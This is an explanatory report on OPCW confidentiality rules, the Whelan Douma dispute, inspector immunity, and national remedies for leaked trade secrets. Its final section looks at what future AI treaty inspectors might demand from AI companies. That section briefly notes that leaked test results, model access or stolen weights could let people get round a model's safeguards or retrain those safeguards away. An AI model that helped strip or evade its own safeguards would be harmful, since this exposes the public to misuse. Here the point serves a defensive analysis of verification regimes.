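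Whelan's main complaint is that the final report left out the opinion of German toxicologists, who had ruled out chlorine as the cause of death of more than 40 victims. He says he wrote to Arias about this in March 2019 and received no reply, and that when he then asked for a meeting, the Director-General's office told him to send another letter by post. Arias eventually answered in June, reminding Whelan of his secrecy agreement. In August an official passed on Arias's instruction "to not engage with this person" to two colleagues. Whelan learned of that message only when the OPCW submitted it in the later legal case.

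Henderson also put his concerns to a special session of the UN Security Council, according to the Ron Paul Institute's *New leaks shatter OPCW’s attacks on Douma whistleblowers*, which supports him and Whelan. In October 2019 Whelan had presented his evidence to a sympathetic panel in Brussels under the name "Alex". WikiLeaks published ten documents over the following weeks. Al-bab calls the Brussels presentation an apparently flagrant breach of the confidentiality rules, but the OPCW's published report does not mention it.

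The OPCW's case against Whelan included his letters to Arias, which it said contained Highly Protected information from toxicologists (quoted in Maté 2026, *‘Highly Protected’*). This complaint confirms that the OPCW consulted toxicologists and left their information out of the published report. Maté, a journalist who has long backed the inspectors, treats it as an admission that the OPCW buried the evidence, but it does not show why the information was left out or whether that decision was scientifically wrong.

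The two sides also disagreed about when Whelan stopped needing access. The OPCW told the tribunal that he had completed his handover on 12 July 2018 and had then come to the mission's offices every day demanding documents. Whelan says he asked once, and he quotes a letter in which Arias wrote that Whelan had remained on the team until he finished the handover by 3 August. The organisation's own dates conflict, so it is unclear when his "need to know" ended.

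The Policy offers little protection to an insider who reveals information to report wrongdoing, because a disclosure can be a breach whatever the intention. This may deter staff from raising real problems. For a company it is mostly an advantage, because an inspector could not excuse disclosing its process by claiming a good motive.

### The tribunal's ruling

Whelan took his case to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization (ILO), a court in Geneva that hears disputes between international organisations and their staff. He won after about six years of internal and legal proceedings. The ruling, Judgment No. 5122, attracted little notice until he wrote about it at the end of April 2026. TRANSCEND Media Service links to the judgment in its copy of Maté's article.

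According to the kevorkalmassian newsletter, which sides with Whelan, the tribunal set aside the OPCW's disciplinary decisions of 2020 and 2022. It found that the OPCW had denied Whelan due process by failing to inform him properly of the charges before punishing him. The tribunal awarded him €20,000 in moral damages, which compensate for distress and injury to reputation, and €2,000 in costs. Al-bab, which is critical of Whelan, reports the same grounds and the €20,000 award, so those points are fairly reliable. Whelan had asked for €350,000.

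The OPCW had maintained that it followed its procedures carefully. It had invited both men to The Hague at its own expense to review the draft report, and said that Whelan set conditions its rules did not allow. The Policy may have contributed to the problem, because it lets the Director-General punish former staff without first asking the disciplinary committee for a recommendation. This removes one chance for the accused to learn the exact charges and answer them.

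Whelan and his supporters see the ruling as a vindication. He argues that documents from the case confirm the inspectors' claims that evidence was withheld and that managers refused to listen. Al-bab replies that the tribunal decided the case on disciplinary procedure, without considering whether his claims about Douma were true. The newsletter accepts that the tribunal did not rule on the wider dispute over the evidence. The procedural ruling also did not establish that Whelan had kept to the confidentiality rules.

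According to al-bab, the tribunal appears to have called for the OPCW to withdraw the investigation report, which was still on the organisation's website when al-bab wrote about the ruling. The report remains the fullest public account of an OPCW breach investigation, but the sanctions that followed it against one of the two men no longer stand.

No company lost anything at Douma, so the OPCW never had to put a value on a trade secret or decide whether a competitor had used one. But the case does show that an inspector who really had stolen a recipe could go to the tribunal and might have the punishment overturned because of a mistake in procedure, years later, when witnesses had moved on and the process was in use elsewhere. The solvent maker could not ask the tribunal for a harsher punishment, because it hears complaints from staff, not from the companies they inspect.

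## Immunity of inspectors and compensation through national courts

If the OPCW's own procedures give the owners of the solvent factory no compensation, they could sue the OPCW, the inspector who leaked the process, the competitor that bought it, or their own government. Immunity, which protects international organisations and their staff from legal proceedings in national courts, blocks the claim against the OPCW and may block the one against the inspector. The competitor has no immunity but may be in another country, beyond the court's jurisdiction. Whether a government will pay depends on its laws. The United States lets companies sue it for what OPCW staff do, while Australia and Britain have no similar law.

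### Suing the OPCW

Article VIII of the Chemical Weapons Convention (reproduced in Acts Online's *Article VIII*) gives the OPCW "such privileges and immunities as are necessary for the exercise of its functions" in each member state. Agreements between the OPCW and each government set the details. Dojas, a former legal adviser to the OPCW, reports in *Los privilegios e inmunidades de la Organización para la Prohibición de las Armas Químicas* that governments had signed 51 of these agreements by August 2015 and that 35 were in force. The OPCW's model agreement gives it immunity from every kind of legal process unless the OPCW expressly agrees otherwise.

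The OPCW's headquarters agreement with the Netherlands gives it immunity for its official activities, with two exceptions. People can sue over traffic accidents involving OPCW vehicles if insurance does not cover the damage, and over deaths or injuries that the organisation or its staff cause in the Netherlands. Neither exception allows a company to sue over the loss of a trade secret.

The agreement also puts the OPCW's archives beyond the reach of the courts, so the solvent maker could not force the organisation to hand over its log of who had opened the factory's file. Even if the company won a judgment, it might not be able to enforce it. In the Resodikromo case, a 2007 employment dispute, the appeal court in The Hague refused to let a claimant enforce a ruling against the OPCW's property. A waiver of immunity from being sued does not extend to seizing assets.

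### Suing the inspector

Part II of the Convention's Verification Annex, reproduced on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, gives inspectors much the same protection as diplomats while they are in the country for an inspection. The police cannot arrest them, prosecutors cannot charge them, and they do not have to give evidence. Their papers are also protected. Most civil claims against them are barred, although the diplomatic rules that the Annex adopts allow claims over private business they conduct in the host country.

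After an inspector leaves, immunity covers only what they did "in the exercise of their official functions". Reading a solvent factory's control panels is an official act, but selling the recipe to a competitor six months later looks like a private one. The Annex itself forbids inspectors from doing business for personal profit in the inspected country.

British courts have read a similar rule for diplomats narrowly. In *Reyes v Al-Malki* (2017), the UK Supreme Court held that a Saudi diplomat who had left his post could not claim immunity over his treatment of a domestic worker, because employing her was not part of his official functions. By the same reasoning, a former inspector would have difficulty claiming immunity for selling a recipe.

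The position in the Netherlands is similar. Dojas explains that staff below the senior grade of P-5 have no immunity there from criminal prosecution for acts outside their duties. An inspector below P-5 who sold the design in The Hague could therefore be prosecuted there without a waiver of immunity.

The inspector could still argue that the real wrong was copying the information during the visit, while they were on duty. A court would have to decide which act the claim was about, perhaps after a year or two of argument. The company would also have to prove the sale without access to OPCW files, and an inspector may not have enough money to cover the loss.

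### Lifting immunity

A waiver of immunity removes the argument about official acts. Under the Verification Annex, the Director-General may waive an inspector's immunity if the immunity would impede the course of justice and waiving it would not harm the operation of the treaty. Paragraph 20 of the Confidentiality Annex also allows the Director-General to waive immunity for serious breaches.

The Policy on Confidentiality (OPCW, 2019) narrows the second power by also requiring proof of individual responsibility and of damage. The Director-General should also consult in confidence about which country's courts could hear the case. The employee can appeal against the waiver, which may delay the case by years. Brendan Whelan's appeal against his punishment in the Douma case took about six years.

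According to Dojas, each employee signs a secrecy agreement acknowledging that a breach may lead to a waiver of immunity, followed by prosecution or a claim for damages in a member state's courts.

Even after an inspector's immunity is waived, some country must have jurisdiction, the legal authority to hear the case. Suppose an Argentine inspector copied the solvent design in Britain, carried it to The Hague and sold it in Dubai. Up to four countries might have jurisdiction, or each might expect another to act. Under the Policy, a country with jurisdiction should bring proceedings if the Director-General or an affected government asks, but governments decide case by case whether their law applies. The Conference may consider a common arrangement. The known sanctions in the Douma case did not include a waiver, so there is no public example of how the mechanism would work for a leak.

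### Paragraph 22

Under paragraph 22 of the Confidentiality Annex, the OPCW "shall not be held liable" when its staff breach confidentiality. This protection is separate from immunity, which stops a court from hearing a claim and which the organisation can waive. Even if a court could hear a company's claim against the OPCW, the company would still lose because paragraph 22 removes the OPCW's liability.

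Under the general rules that the UN's International Law Commission set out in 2011, an international organisation is responsible for wrongful acts its staff commit in their official capacity, even if they exceed their authority. The rules let a treaty provide otherwise, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does for breaches of confidentiality. *OPCW Responsibility vis-à-vis Breaches of Confidentiality by its Staff*, a journal article, notes that the OPCW's regime differs from those of other organisations even though its staff have wide access to information about members' chemical activities.

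The main practical reason is probably money. The OPCW's annual budget is roughly €80 million, nearly all of it from governments. A single $50 million damages award would take more than half of that, and member states would have to cover the shortfall or cut inspections.

Paragraph 22 covers only breaches "committed by" members of the Secretariat, so it may not apply if hackers stole the solvent factory's file because the OPCW had left a server unprotected. The immunity would still stop the company from suing, but Britain could make this argument in a dispute before the Confidentiality Commission. Paragraph 22 also does not protect the individual inspector, the buyer or any government.

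### Why inspectors have immunity

Immunity exists mainly to protect inspectors from the governments they inspect. In September 1991 Iraq kept 44 UN and IAEA inspectors in a Baghdad car park for four days after they found documents about its nuclear weapons programme and refused to return them. In 2019 Iran briefly stopped an IAEA inspector from leaving the country, saying she had tested positive for traces of explosives. Without immunity, an Iranian prosecutor could charge Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, over Iran's claim that he passed information to its enemies.

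Without immunity for inspectors, a government could use a lawsuit instead of soldiers to keep them from leaving with evidence. Evidence of a violation is often commercially sensitive, so a government making nerve agents in a pesticide plant could have the plant's owner sue the inspectors for stealing trade secrets and ask a local judge to stop them from taking their samples away. Even an unsuccessful case might make the next team more cautious. Inspectors also work in dozens of countries and could not reasonably learn each country's law well enough to avoid being sued.

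These reasons do not justify protecting an inspector who sells a company's recipe, because that is not part of an inspector's job. They also apply mainly to the courts of the inspected country. An international tribunal would not be under that government's control, and OPCW staff already take their own complaints to one in Geneva. Governments could let companies bring claims there without exposing inspectors to local pressure.

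The Director-General decides whether to waive immunity and also heads the organisation whose employee is accused. He or she may worry that a waiver would discourage recruits, or that a trial would publicise a former inspector's account of how the OPCW handles secrets. The Netherlands can seek arbitration over whether an official has abused their immunity, but a company cannot.

### *Waite and Kennedy v. Germany*

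European judges have set a loose limit on immunity. Outside companies had supplied two British computer specialists, Richard Waite and Terry Kennedy, to the European Space Agency in Darmstadt. When their work ended, they sued the agency in the German labour courts, arguing that German law made them its employees. The courts accepted the agency's immunity, so the two men complained to the European Court of Human Rights that Germany had denied them their right to a court.

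In 1999 the judges found no violation. They accepted that immunity had a legitimate purpose and asked whether it was proportionate. They said a "material factor" was whether the men had a reasonable alternative way to protect their rights. The judges found that they did, because the men could have gone to the agency's appeals board or claimed against the companies that had supplied them to it.

The solvent maker would have a better argument than the two programmers. It cannot use the OPCW's staff tribunal, and only governments can take a case to the Confidentiality Commission. The OPCW has also promised, in its headquarters agreement and its model agreement with other members, to provide appropriate ways to settle private-law disputes and disputes involving staff whose immunity it has not waived. Dojas lists procedures for staff, contractors and governments, but none for an inspected company.

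A company that sued the OPCW would be unlikely to win, for three reasons. First, the European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2013 that the lack of any alternative remedy does not automatically defeat immunity, in a case that relatives of people killed at Srebrenica had brought over the UN's failure to protect them. Second, immunity may survive even if an organization breaks its promise to provide a procedure for settling claims. The UN made a similar promise but refused to consider compensation for the cholera that its peacekeepers had brought to Haiti, and an American appeals court upheld its immunity in 2016. Third, paragraph 22 of the Convention's Confidentiality Annex exempts the OPCW from liability for breaches of confidentiality by its staff. The right to a court protects people who have an arguable claim in law, and the OPCW could respond that this paragraph leaves the company without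 one.

Dojas thinks a national court might restrict the OPCW's immunity if the claimant had no reasonable alternative, but he considers this unlikely. If it happened, it would probably be in Europe. He notes that Belgian and Swiss courts have even allowed claimants to seize an organisation's assets when they had no other reasonable means of enforcement.

### *Jam v. International Finance Corporation*

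American law developed differently. The International Finance Corporation (IFC), the part of the World Bank that lends to private business, had lent $450 million for a coal-fired power station in Gujarat, India. Budha Ismail Jam and other local people sued the IFC in Washington, saying that the plant had polluted their air, land and water. The lower courts dismissed the case because they treated the IFC's immunity as nearly absolute.

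The Supreme Court reversed that ruling in 2019 by seven votes to one. The International Organizations Immunities Act of 1945 gives organisations the "same immunity" as foreign governments. Foreign governments had almost complete immunity when Congress passed it, but a 1976 law now allows suits over their commercial activities and some civil wrongs. The Court held that an organisation's immunity changes along with that of governments. The villagers still lost because the lower courts found that their claim was based on events in India, not on the IFC's business in the United States. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case again in 2022.

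The ruling matters to the OPCW because President Clinton brought it under the 1945 Act by executive order in June 1997. An American company could therefore argue that the OPCW has only the immunity of a foreign government. The OPCW would answer that the Convention gives it more, and the order preserves any immunity it has under a treaty. This defence may be weak, because in 2022 an appeals court in Washington rejected a similar argument from the Pan American Health Organization, which relied on the World Health Organization's constitution. The immunity clause in that constitution is worded much like Article VIII and also leaves the details to later agreements.

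Even so, the exceptions to immunity are poorly suited to the theft of a recipe. The commercial exception is hard to apply because inspecting a factory is not commerce. The tort exception covers loss of property in the United States that an employee causes within the scope of their job, and courts have generally required the whole tort to take place there. A claim over a design that an employee sold abroad for private gain would probably fail both conditions. If it met them, the court would still have to apply paragraph 22.

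### How compensation dropped out of the treaty

The countries that prepared for the OPCW's opening knew that this left companies without compensation. A group of government experts was supposed to discuss proposals on "compensation for losses caused by breach of confidentiality", but the Preparatory Commission for the OPCW's *Expert Group on Confidentiality Eighth Report* (1995) records that nobody made any. After a general discussion, the group recommended that the OPCW's staff and national governments study the matter further. It spent most of its limited time on the Confidentiality Commission and the draft Policy.

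The group described compensation as one of three unfinished tasks that would remain important and urgent after the Policy was approved. The other two concerned national courts' power to try inspectors and other people who leak information. The draft Policy did not prescribe compensation but suggested that governments could address it in bilateral agreements or other arrangements with the OPCW. The Policy now in force uses nearly the same wording.

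No government came forward, presumably because each would have had to contribute to a fund that compensated other countries' companies. But the sentence about bilateral agreements leaves governments another option. Britain, for example, could ask for a compensation clause in the solvent factory's facility agreement, although the OPCW would probably object, citing paragraph 22 and the need to treat members alike.

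### The American law

The United States dealt with the problem in its own legislation. During the Senate's 1997 debate on ratifying the Chemical Weapons Convention, opponents warned that foreign inspectors would spy on American industry. Congress responded in the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of October 1998, whose *General Provisions* include a section on the civil liability of the United States, now 22 U.S.C. 6713. The State Department, as the American National Authority under *Ex. Ord. No. 13128* (1999), handles the first stage of the claims.

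The law allows companies to sue the US government for the acts of OPCW staff, whom the government neither employs nor controls. The government may not use its own sovereign immunity as a defence. A company can bring either of two kinds of claim.

A takings claim relies on the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution, which requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. Normally an official's unauthorised act does not count as a taking, because the government never chose to take anything. The section avoids this problem by treating anything done under the Convention as done by the United States for a public purpose. It covers all OPCW employees, including analysts in The Hague who never visit a plant.

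A tort claim is for money damages for a wrong under the Constitution, federal law or state law. The rules differ in ways that would affect a company's choice.

| | Takings claim | Tort claim |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Court of Federal Claims in Washington (or a district court, up to $10,000) | Federal district court |
| Notice to the State Department | At least one year before filing | None in this section |
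| Burden of proof | Shifts to the government after an initial showing | Stays with the company |
| Usual measure of payment | Market value of what was taken | The company's losses |

During the notice year the State Department must pursue whatever diplomatic and other remedies it considers appropriate, including those in the Convention. The year does not count towards the time limit for suing. The duty to pursue remedies should help a company that would otherwise have to persuade officials to raise its case, though officials decide how hard to press. The government might also end up contradicting itself, by telling the OPCW that its inspector stole a secret and then denying the theft in court.

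The burden of proof is the provision that helps the company most. Once the company makes a prima facie case that OPCW staff, acting under the Convention, disclosed or took its proprietary information without permission, the government must disprove the claim. If the evidence is evenly balanced, the company wins, whereas in an ordinary lawsuit it would lose.

The court has to consider several things in deciding whether the company has made its initial case:

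- the value and significance of the information
- how available it already was
- how far it rests on patents, trade secrets or other intellectual property
- whether the technology appeared elsewhere "a reasonable time after the inspection".

The last item lets a company rely on timing. If a competitor starts using an unusual catalyst 18 months after an inspection, that is evidence, even if nobody saw a document being passed on. The company would benefit from keeping dated records of how its process differed from everyone else's before the visit.

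The government might object that an inspector who sells a secret is a thief acting alone, not "under the color of the Convention". But the section is about information that staff have disclosed or taken "without authorization", so it must cover some misconduct, and it would have little left to apply to if it excluded every theft.

### Recovering the money

The U.S. Code also allows an American citizen or business to claim damages in a federal court from a foreign person or company that acquires, passes on or uses property as a result of such a tort. It does not allow these claims against foreign governments.

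If the United States government has to pay compensation, its policy is to recover the money. The Attorney General may seek repayment in international tribunals and in the courts of the inspector's country. If the inspector was acting on that country's instructions and the country refuses to repay the United States, the Attorney General may sue that country in Washington. The law also requires sanctions.

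| Target | Trigger | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|
| The OPCW employee responsible | A court has held the United States liable for their conduct | 10 years |
| Foreign people and companies that knowingly helped or induced the disclosure | The same | 10 years |
| A foreign government that knowingly did so | The President finds "persuasive information" of it | 5 years |

Sanctioned people and companies lose access to American arms, controlled exports and bank loans, and the President must freeze their property in the United States. Aircraft they own cannot land there except in an emergency. A sanctioned government also loses most American aid. The President may lift the sanctions on a government for national security reasons, and the United States may suspend any sanctions if the target pays in full.

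Visa bans reach further, covering present and former OPCW employees who wilfully disclosed American business secrets, if this caused a loss for which the United States was found liable. Where an American owns a proven claim to the information, the bans also cover people who trade in it and the officers and controlling shareholders of companies involved in its disclosure. The spouses, minor children and agents of all these people are excluded too. A chemist who plans to work at an American university might fear a visa ban more than a written censure from the OPCW.

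The sanctions on inspectors and buyers take effect only after a court has held the United States liable, so they do not apply if the company settles quietly or never sues.

The section protects companies against OPCW staff, but most known leaks of inspectorates' information came from governments. If a foreign official sold a declaration that the OPCW had sent to the official's government, the American company might have no claim against the US government, because no OPCW employee had leaked anything. The company could argue that the Secretariat had been careless in sending the declaration, but the Convention requires the Secretariat to send it.

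### Whether anyone has used it

No reported court decision appears to have awarded money under the section for an OPCW inspector's conduct, and there appears to be no public record of sanctions under it. Dojas, who had inside knowledge of the organisation's legal affairs, wrote that the OPCW had protected its immunities with almost no legal conflict.

A company might have given notice and settled privately within the year, and the public would probably not know. More likely, no company has found evidence strong enough to start a claim. Government escorts reduce the risk, and a company that loses a secret may blame a former employee. Because nobody has tested the law, it is also unclear whether "under the color of the Convention" covers a sale years after the inspector has left the OPCW, among other basic questions.

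The law may still have had an effect. The United States has to pay if inspectors steal, so it has a financial reason to examine the names on the OPCW's list, send experienced escorts and help companies prepare. Governments without such a law have weaker reasons to do so.

### Australia and Britain

Australia took the opposite approach. Section 103 of its *Chemical Weapons (Prohibition) Act 1994*, as passed, provides that nothing in the Act makes Australia liable for what the OPCW or its inspectors do when carrying out the Convention there. Section 103 does not forbid claims under other laws, but the Act does not create a claim for lost secrets. It does have a section on compensation for damage to electronic equipment.

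The Act's secrecy section applies to Australian officials, consultants and national inspectors, but it does not list OPCW inspectors. The maximum penalty is two years in prison. Courts may hear prosecutions under the Act in private if chemical technology might otherwise become public. This protection would be useful in any country, because a company that has to describe its process in open court may disclose the secret again.

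Britain's implementing law gives inspectors immunities while they are in the country for an inspection or passing through on the way to one. The *Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (Immunities and Privileges) Order 2001* covers the OPCW itself and was to take effect with an agreement between Britain and the OPCW. Britain has no counterpart to the American right to sue. If a British official leaked the solvent factory's data, the official could go to prison and the owners might sue the government for breach of confidence. But if an OPCW inspector leaked it, the government would have no obvious duty to compensate the owners.

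The Australian and British position is defensible. A government does not usually compensate its citizens for crimes that other people's employees commit, and a company that loses a secret to a visiting customer bears the loss itself. However, the company can choose its customers, whereas the law requires it to admit the inspectors.

### When the government itself leaks

A company's data reaches its own government before it reaches the OPCW, so a leak may come from that government. In the United States, the ordinary remedies for such a leak are older than the Convention and apply to many kinds of business data.

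The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for a federal employee to disclose business secrets without legal authority. The penalty is up to a year in prison and the loss of the job, while the separate offence for chemical weapons data carries up to five years. In *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979), the Supreme Court held that the Act does not give companies a private right to sue, though they may ask a court to review an agency's decision to release their information. Such a review can prevent disclosure only if the company learns of the plan before the information is released.

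A company seeking compensation can use the Federal Tort Claims Act, which makes the US government liable for many wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work. The company must first file a claim with the agency, normally within two years, and give it six months to respond. A judge decides the case without a jury and cannot award punitive damages. The Act excludes decisions that involve policy discretion, and agencies usually try this defence first.

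That defence failed in a case similar to what the solvent maker fears. The Food and Drug Administration had put manufacturing information about a thyroid medicine on its website, and the manufacturer, Jerome Stevens Pharmaceuticals, sued. In 2005 the federal appeals court in Washington allowed the tort claim to go ahead, because officials have no discretion to disclose information when the Trade Secrets Act forbids it. However, the employee must have been acting within the scope of their job, and the government would argue that an official who sold a file for private gain was acting outside it.

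The third remedy is a claim under the takings clause. *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* held that a trade secret can be property that the government must pay for if it takes it, but the result depended largely on when Monsanto had submitted its data. From 1972 to 1978 the pesticide law guaranteed that the regulator would keep data that companies marked as trade secrets confidential. Monsanto could reasonably rely on that guarantee, so disclosing or using data submitted in that period could be a taking. The Court found no taking for data submitted before the guarantee, or after a 1978 amendment set out how the regulator might use it.

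Applied to chemical weapons data, the ruling supports arguments on both sides. The law bars agencies from releasing confidential business information to the public, which resembles the promise of 1972, but it also requires disclosure when the government finds this to be in the national interest. If a company's data came out under that exception, the government would argue that the law had given the company notice. The company could reply that Monsanto chose to submit its data in exchange for permission to sell pesticides, whereas the law requires a solvent maker to report. This compulsion seems to strengthen the company's argument, because in 2002 a federal appeals court struck down as a taking a Massachusetts law that would have forced cigarette makers to reveal their ingredients.

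### A $50 million theft

Suppose OPCW inspectors visit an American plant in 2027. One of them copies the design of a process that cuts the plant's energy use by a third. In 2028 the inspector sells it for $2 million to a foreign rival, which opens a new plant the next year. The American company has to cut its prices to compete and loses $10 million in profit a year from 2029 to 2033, or $50 million in all. In 2030 an engineer who has left the rival gives the American company copies of the company's own drawings with the rival's logo on them.

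All of these figures are invented, and the times below are rough estimates that assume competent lawyers and no unusual delays.

| Route | Time from the discovery | What the company must prove | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sue the OPCW | About a year | An exception to immunity, then a way round paragraph 22 | Nothing |
| Sue the inspector | 2 to 8 years | Who copied the design, and that the sale was private or immunity has been waived | Part of the $2 million |
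| Sue the rival | 3 to 6 years | That it knew, or should have known, that the design was stolen | Anything from nothing to $50 million |
| Ask for an import ban | 18 months to 2 years | Theft of the secret and harm to an American industry | No money, but the rival loses American customers |
| Takings claim against the United States | 4 to 6 years | Enough to shift the burden to the government | About $38 million plus interest |
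| Tort claim against the United States | 3 to 5 years | The whole case | Up to $50 million |

The company should begin with the drawings. They show that the rival has the design but not how the rival got it, and the government will suggest that it came from a dishonest employee, a contractor or a hacker. The company needs to show that the copy matches what the inspectors saw. If the drawings contain a valve that the company replaced a month after the 2027 visit, the copy must date from before the replacement, and few people may have had access by then. The engineer might also know who arranged the purchase.

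The company would then ask the State Department to demand an OPCW investigation and, on the same day, give notice of its takings claim, so that the investigation and the claim proceed together. If the Director-General finds the inspector responsible, the company has nearly made its prima facie case. If the investigation finds nothing, the company can still use the drawings and the fact that the rival's plant opened two years after the inspection.

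The takings claim would probably pay less than the full loss because the usual measure is what the property was worth when the government took it. A buyer who wanted a 10% annual return would pay about $38 million for a secret that earns $10 million a year for five years. Interest from 2028 would make up some of the difference. The tort claim could cover the full lost profit, but the company would carry the burden of proof throughout. The company would probably file both claims, in different courts, but could not keep two payments for the same loss. Federal law limits when a company can have claims over the same facts pending in the two courts, so its lawyers would have to plan the order of filing.

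Suing the rival is more useful if it has property or customers in the United States. If it has neither, an American judgment may be impossible to collect, and a court in its home country may be unsympathetic. If it sells to American customers, an import ban may be possible. In a 2011 case about cast steel railway wheels, a federal appeals court confirmed that the US International Trade Commission could block imports made with a stolen process, even though the theft happened entirely in China. A ban would not recover the lost $50 million, but it could end the price cuts in the American market before 2033.

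If the United States paid $38 million, it would have to impose sanctions on the inspector and, if the rival had knowingly induced the sale, on the rival too. A rival that needed American banks or controlled equipment might then pay the $38 million to have the sanctions suspended. A rival that dealt only with customers in its own country could ignore the sanctions, and American taxpayers would bear the cost.

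If the same thing happened to the British ink-solvent factory, its owners would not have the last two routes in the table. They could still sue the former inspector or the rival, or ask their government to complain to the OPCW. British regulations of 2018 let a court order a company to stop importing or selling goods that benefit significantly from a stolen trade secret, so the owners would have their best chance if the rival tried to sell its solvent in Britain.

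## What AI companies would have to disclose, and how it could be kept from inspectors

A solvent maker's most valuable secret is usually its process, but an AI company has several kinds of secret, some far more damaging to lose than others. They include compute data (records of which chips it has and how much calculation each training run used), training code and methods, and model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model). Anyone who has the weights can run the model.

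No international body inspects AI companies yet. Researchers published several designs for one in 2025 and 2026, and these are the best guide to what inspectors would want to see.

### What the proposals would require

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues, most of them at the American research institute RAND, propose that companies report which large computer clusters they own and what they use them for. The reports on use would cover only activities that use thousands of AI chips for several months, and would include weights, training code, training data and the data that customers type in. Companies would submit this information through technology that lets inspectors test the data without reading it. The paper doesn't specify which organisation should do the checking, and so who would be responsible for a leak.

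*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) assumes that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work and may still have to accept checks on it. Its design therefore has to keep secrets from the inspectors. The paper estimates that governments could not verify rules on data-centre computing today, but could after five years of serious effort.

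Inspectors would need less information from companies if the rules were narrower. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) covers three aims: finding AI chips, confirming that known chips are not being used for a large training run, and checking that the results of model tests are genuine. Inspectors can look for chips without seeing any code.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants to halt work on superintelligent AI, has gone furthest by drafting a treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a limit some developers already exceeded in 2025. Governments would have to report any run above 10²² operations before it started. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025,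 could reach the reporting threshold in about a week.

The report would include all the training code and data. American and Chinese inspectors would have to be at the site and approve the training run in writing. They would read the data under supervision, with a log of who had seen what, and could not take data or storage devices away.

Other clauses weaken this protection. The treaty's technical body could ask for copies of the model at any stage, including the finished one. It would also have to give the American and Chinese governments everything it received or produced, and it "does not filter or withhold information" from them. MIRI's reason is that neither government would trust an agreement its own analysts could not check. But an American company's training code could then reach the government of its main foreign competitors, and a Chinese company would face the same risk. Under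 a later article, governments will not gain access to models they did not train, so it is unclear whether the two governments would also receive the weights.

The draft treaty requires the body to take precautions to protect commercial secrets, but none of its 15 articles covers liability for a leak, compensation or the immunity of staff. The commentary mentions paying for chips that the American government might take over and rewarding whistleblowers, but neither would help a company whose secrets had leaked. The draft also cancels any confidentiality agreement that would stop an employee from reporting a violation. MIRI describes the text as an illustration and leaves many details to later annexes, so negotiators could add the missing terms. Without those terms, a developer would be in much the same position as the British solvent factory.

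### Which leaks would do the most harm

The table lists what inspectors might request, from the least to the most harmful if leaked. The times in the last column are rough estimates that draw on *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026), which puts the cycle of change in AI capabilities at six to 24 months.

| Data | Rule it would help to check | Who would gain from a leak | How long it keeps its value |
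|---|---|---|---|
| Chip counts and locations | Inspectors know about every large cluster | Rivals planning purchases, armies choosing targets | Months for counts, years for locations |
| Compute total for each training run | No run exceeds the limit | Rivals guessing the size and date of the next model | Until soon after release |
| Test results | The company tested for dangerous abilities before release | Rivals, and people looking for weaknesses to exploit | Until the company fixes the weakness or retires the model |
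| Access to the model | The test results are genuine | Rivals who want to imitate its answers, and people trying to get round its safeguards | As long as the model is competitive |
| Training code and methods | The run used only permitted methods | Other developers | Six months to two years |
| Model weights | The model that inspectors tested is the one in use | Anyone with enough chips to run it | One or two years commercially, longer for misuse |

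Baker and colleagues consider data on who owns chips less sensitive than data on how the chips are used, because a rival cannot build a model from ownership data. An enemy could use the chips' locations to choose targets, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were. The largest sites are hard to hide anyway. MIRI thinks intelligence services could probably find a data centre with about 10,000 H100s.

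A rival could still learn something from chip counts. The draft treaty would require a register every 90 days with the location, type, quantity and serial numbers of the chips in every cluster larger than 16 H100s. If a company had 100,000 H100s running at half their maximum speed, a rival could calculate that they can do about 4 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, and so estimate the most compute the company could use for its next model. The compute total for a specific run would reveal the exact amount, much as a production plan would for the solvent factory.

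The most important test results are also the most dangerous to publish. If testers find that a model will explain how to make a nerve agent, a leaked report could show other people how to get the same answer. Under MIRI's proposal, governments would get a summary of the results, but the head of the technical body could publish the details if this might be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction, and the company could not veto publication.

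Customers' data needs separate treatment, because a leak would harm people who never agreed to an inspection. A law firm's questions to a chatbot may contain its clients' secrets.

### Where the chemical comparison holds

Training methods are the closest match to a chemical recipe. A person can read one, remember it and use it elsewhere without leaving a trace. A single idea can also be very valuable. MIRI cites estimates that the computation needed to reach a given ability falls about threefold each year, and that the transformer design behind today's chatbots alone cut it about sevenfold. At that rate, a rival that obtained a secret of similar size would gain nearly two years of ordinary progress.

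Model weights have no equivalent in the chemical industry. Someone who copies them has the product itself, can run as many copies as their chips allow, and can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. The owner still has the original and may not notice the theft. Stealing a drum of thiodiglycol, by contrast, gives the thief one drum to sell but not the knowledge to make more.

Weights are easier to guard than training methods in one respect, because nobody can memorise them. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills a terabyte, so a thief needs a storage device or a network connection, and guards can look for both. Searching inspectors at the door could therefore protect the weights, but it would not stop inspectors from leaving with training methods they had memorised.

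The OPCW's five-year secrecy agreements are too short for many chemical processes, but they would outlast the commercial value of most AI methods. Slow investigations of leaks would be a bigger problem. The OPCW took over six months to investigate the Douma leak, and an AI method could lose between a quarter and all of its value in that time.

If a treaty stopped new training, the best existing models would stay valuable for as long as the ban lasted, because nobody could legally train a better one. A stolen copy of their weights would stay valuable for just as long.

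Andersson Sundén and colleagues also argue that AI inspectors, unlike chemical inspectors, would have to judge whether a capability is dangerous, because sarin has no civilian use but the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. The difference is smaller than this suggests, since most OPCW inspections concern chemicals and plants with ordinary civilian uses. But an inspector at the solvent factory can check quantities against invoices. There is no agreed unit for how dangerous a model is, so AI inspectors would probably need to see more before they could reach a conclusion.

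### Checks on the company's premises

The simplest way to keep data from leaving a company is to examine it there. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of ways to verify AI agreements suggests that inspectors could visit data centres to count chips, look for signs of tampering and audit security. These visits would resemble the short visits to centrifuge plants and reveal little beyond the layout and the type of equipment.

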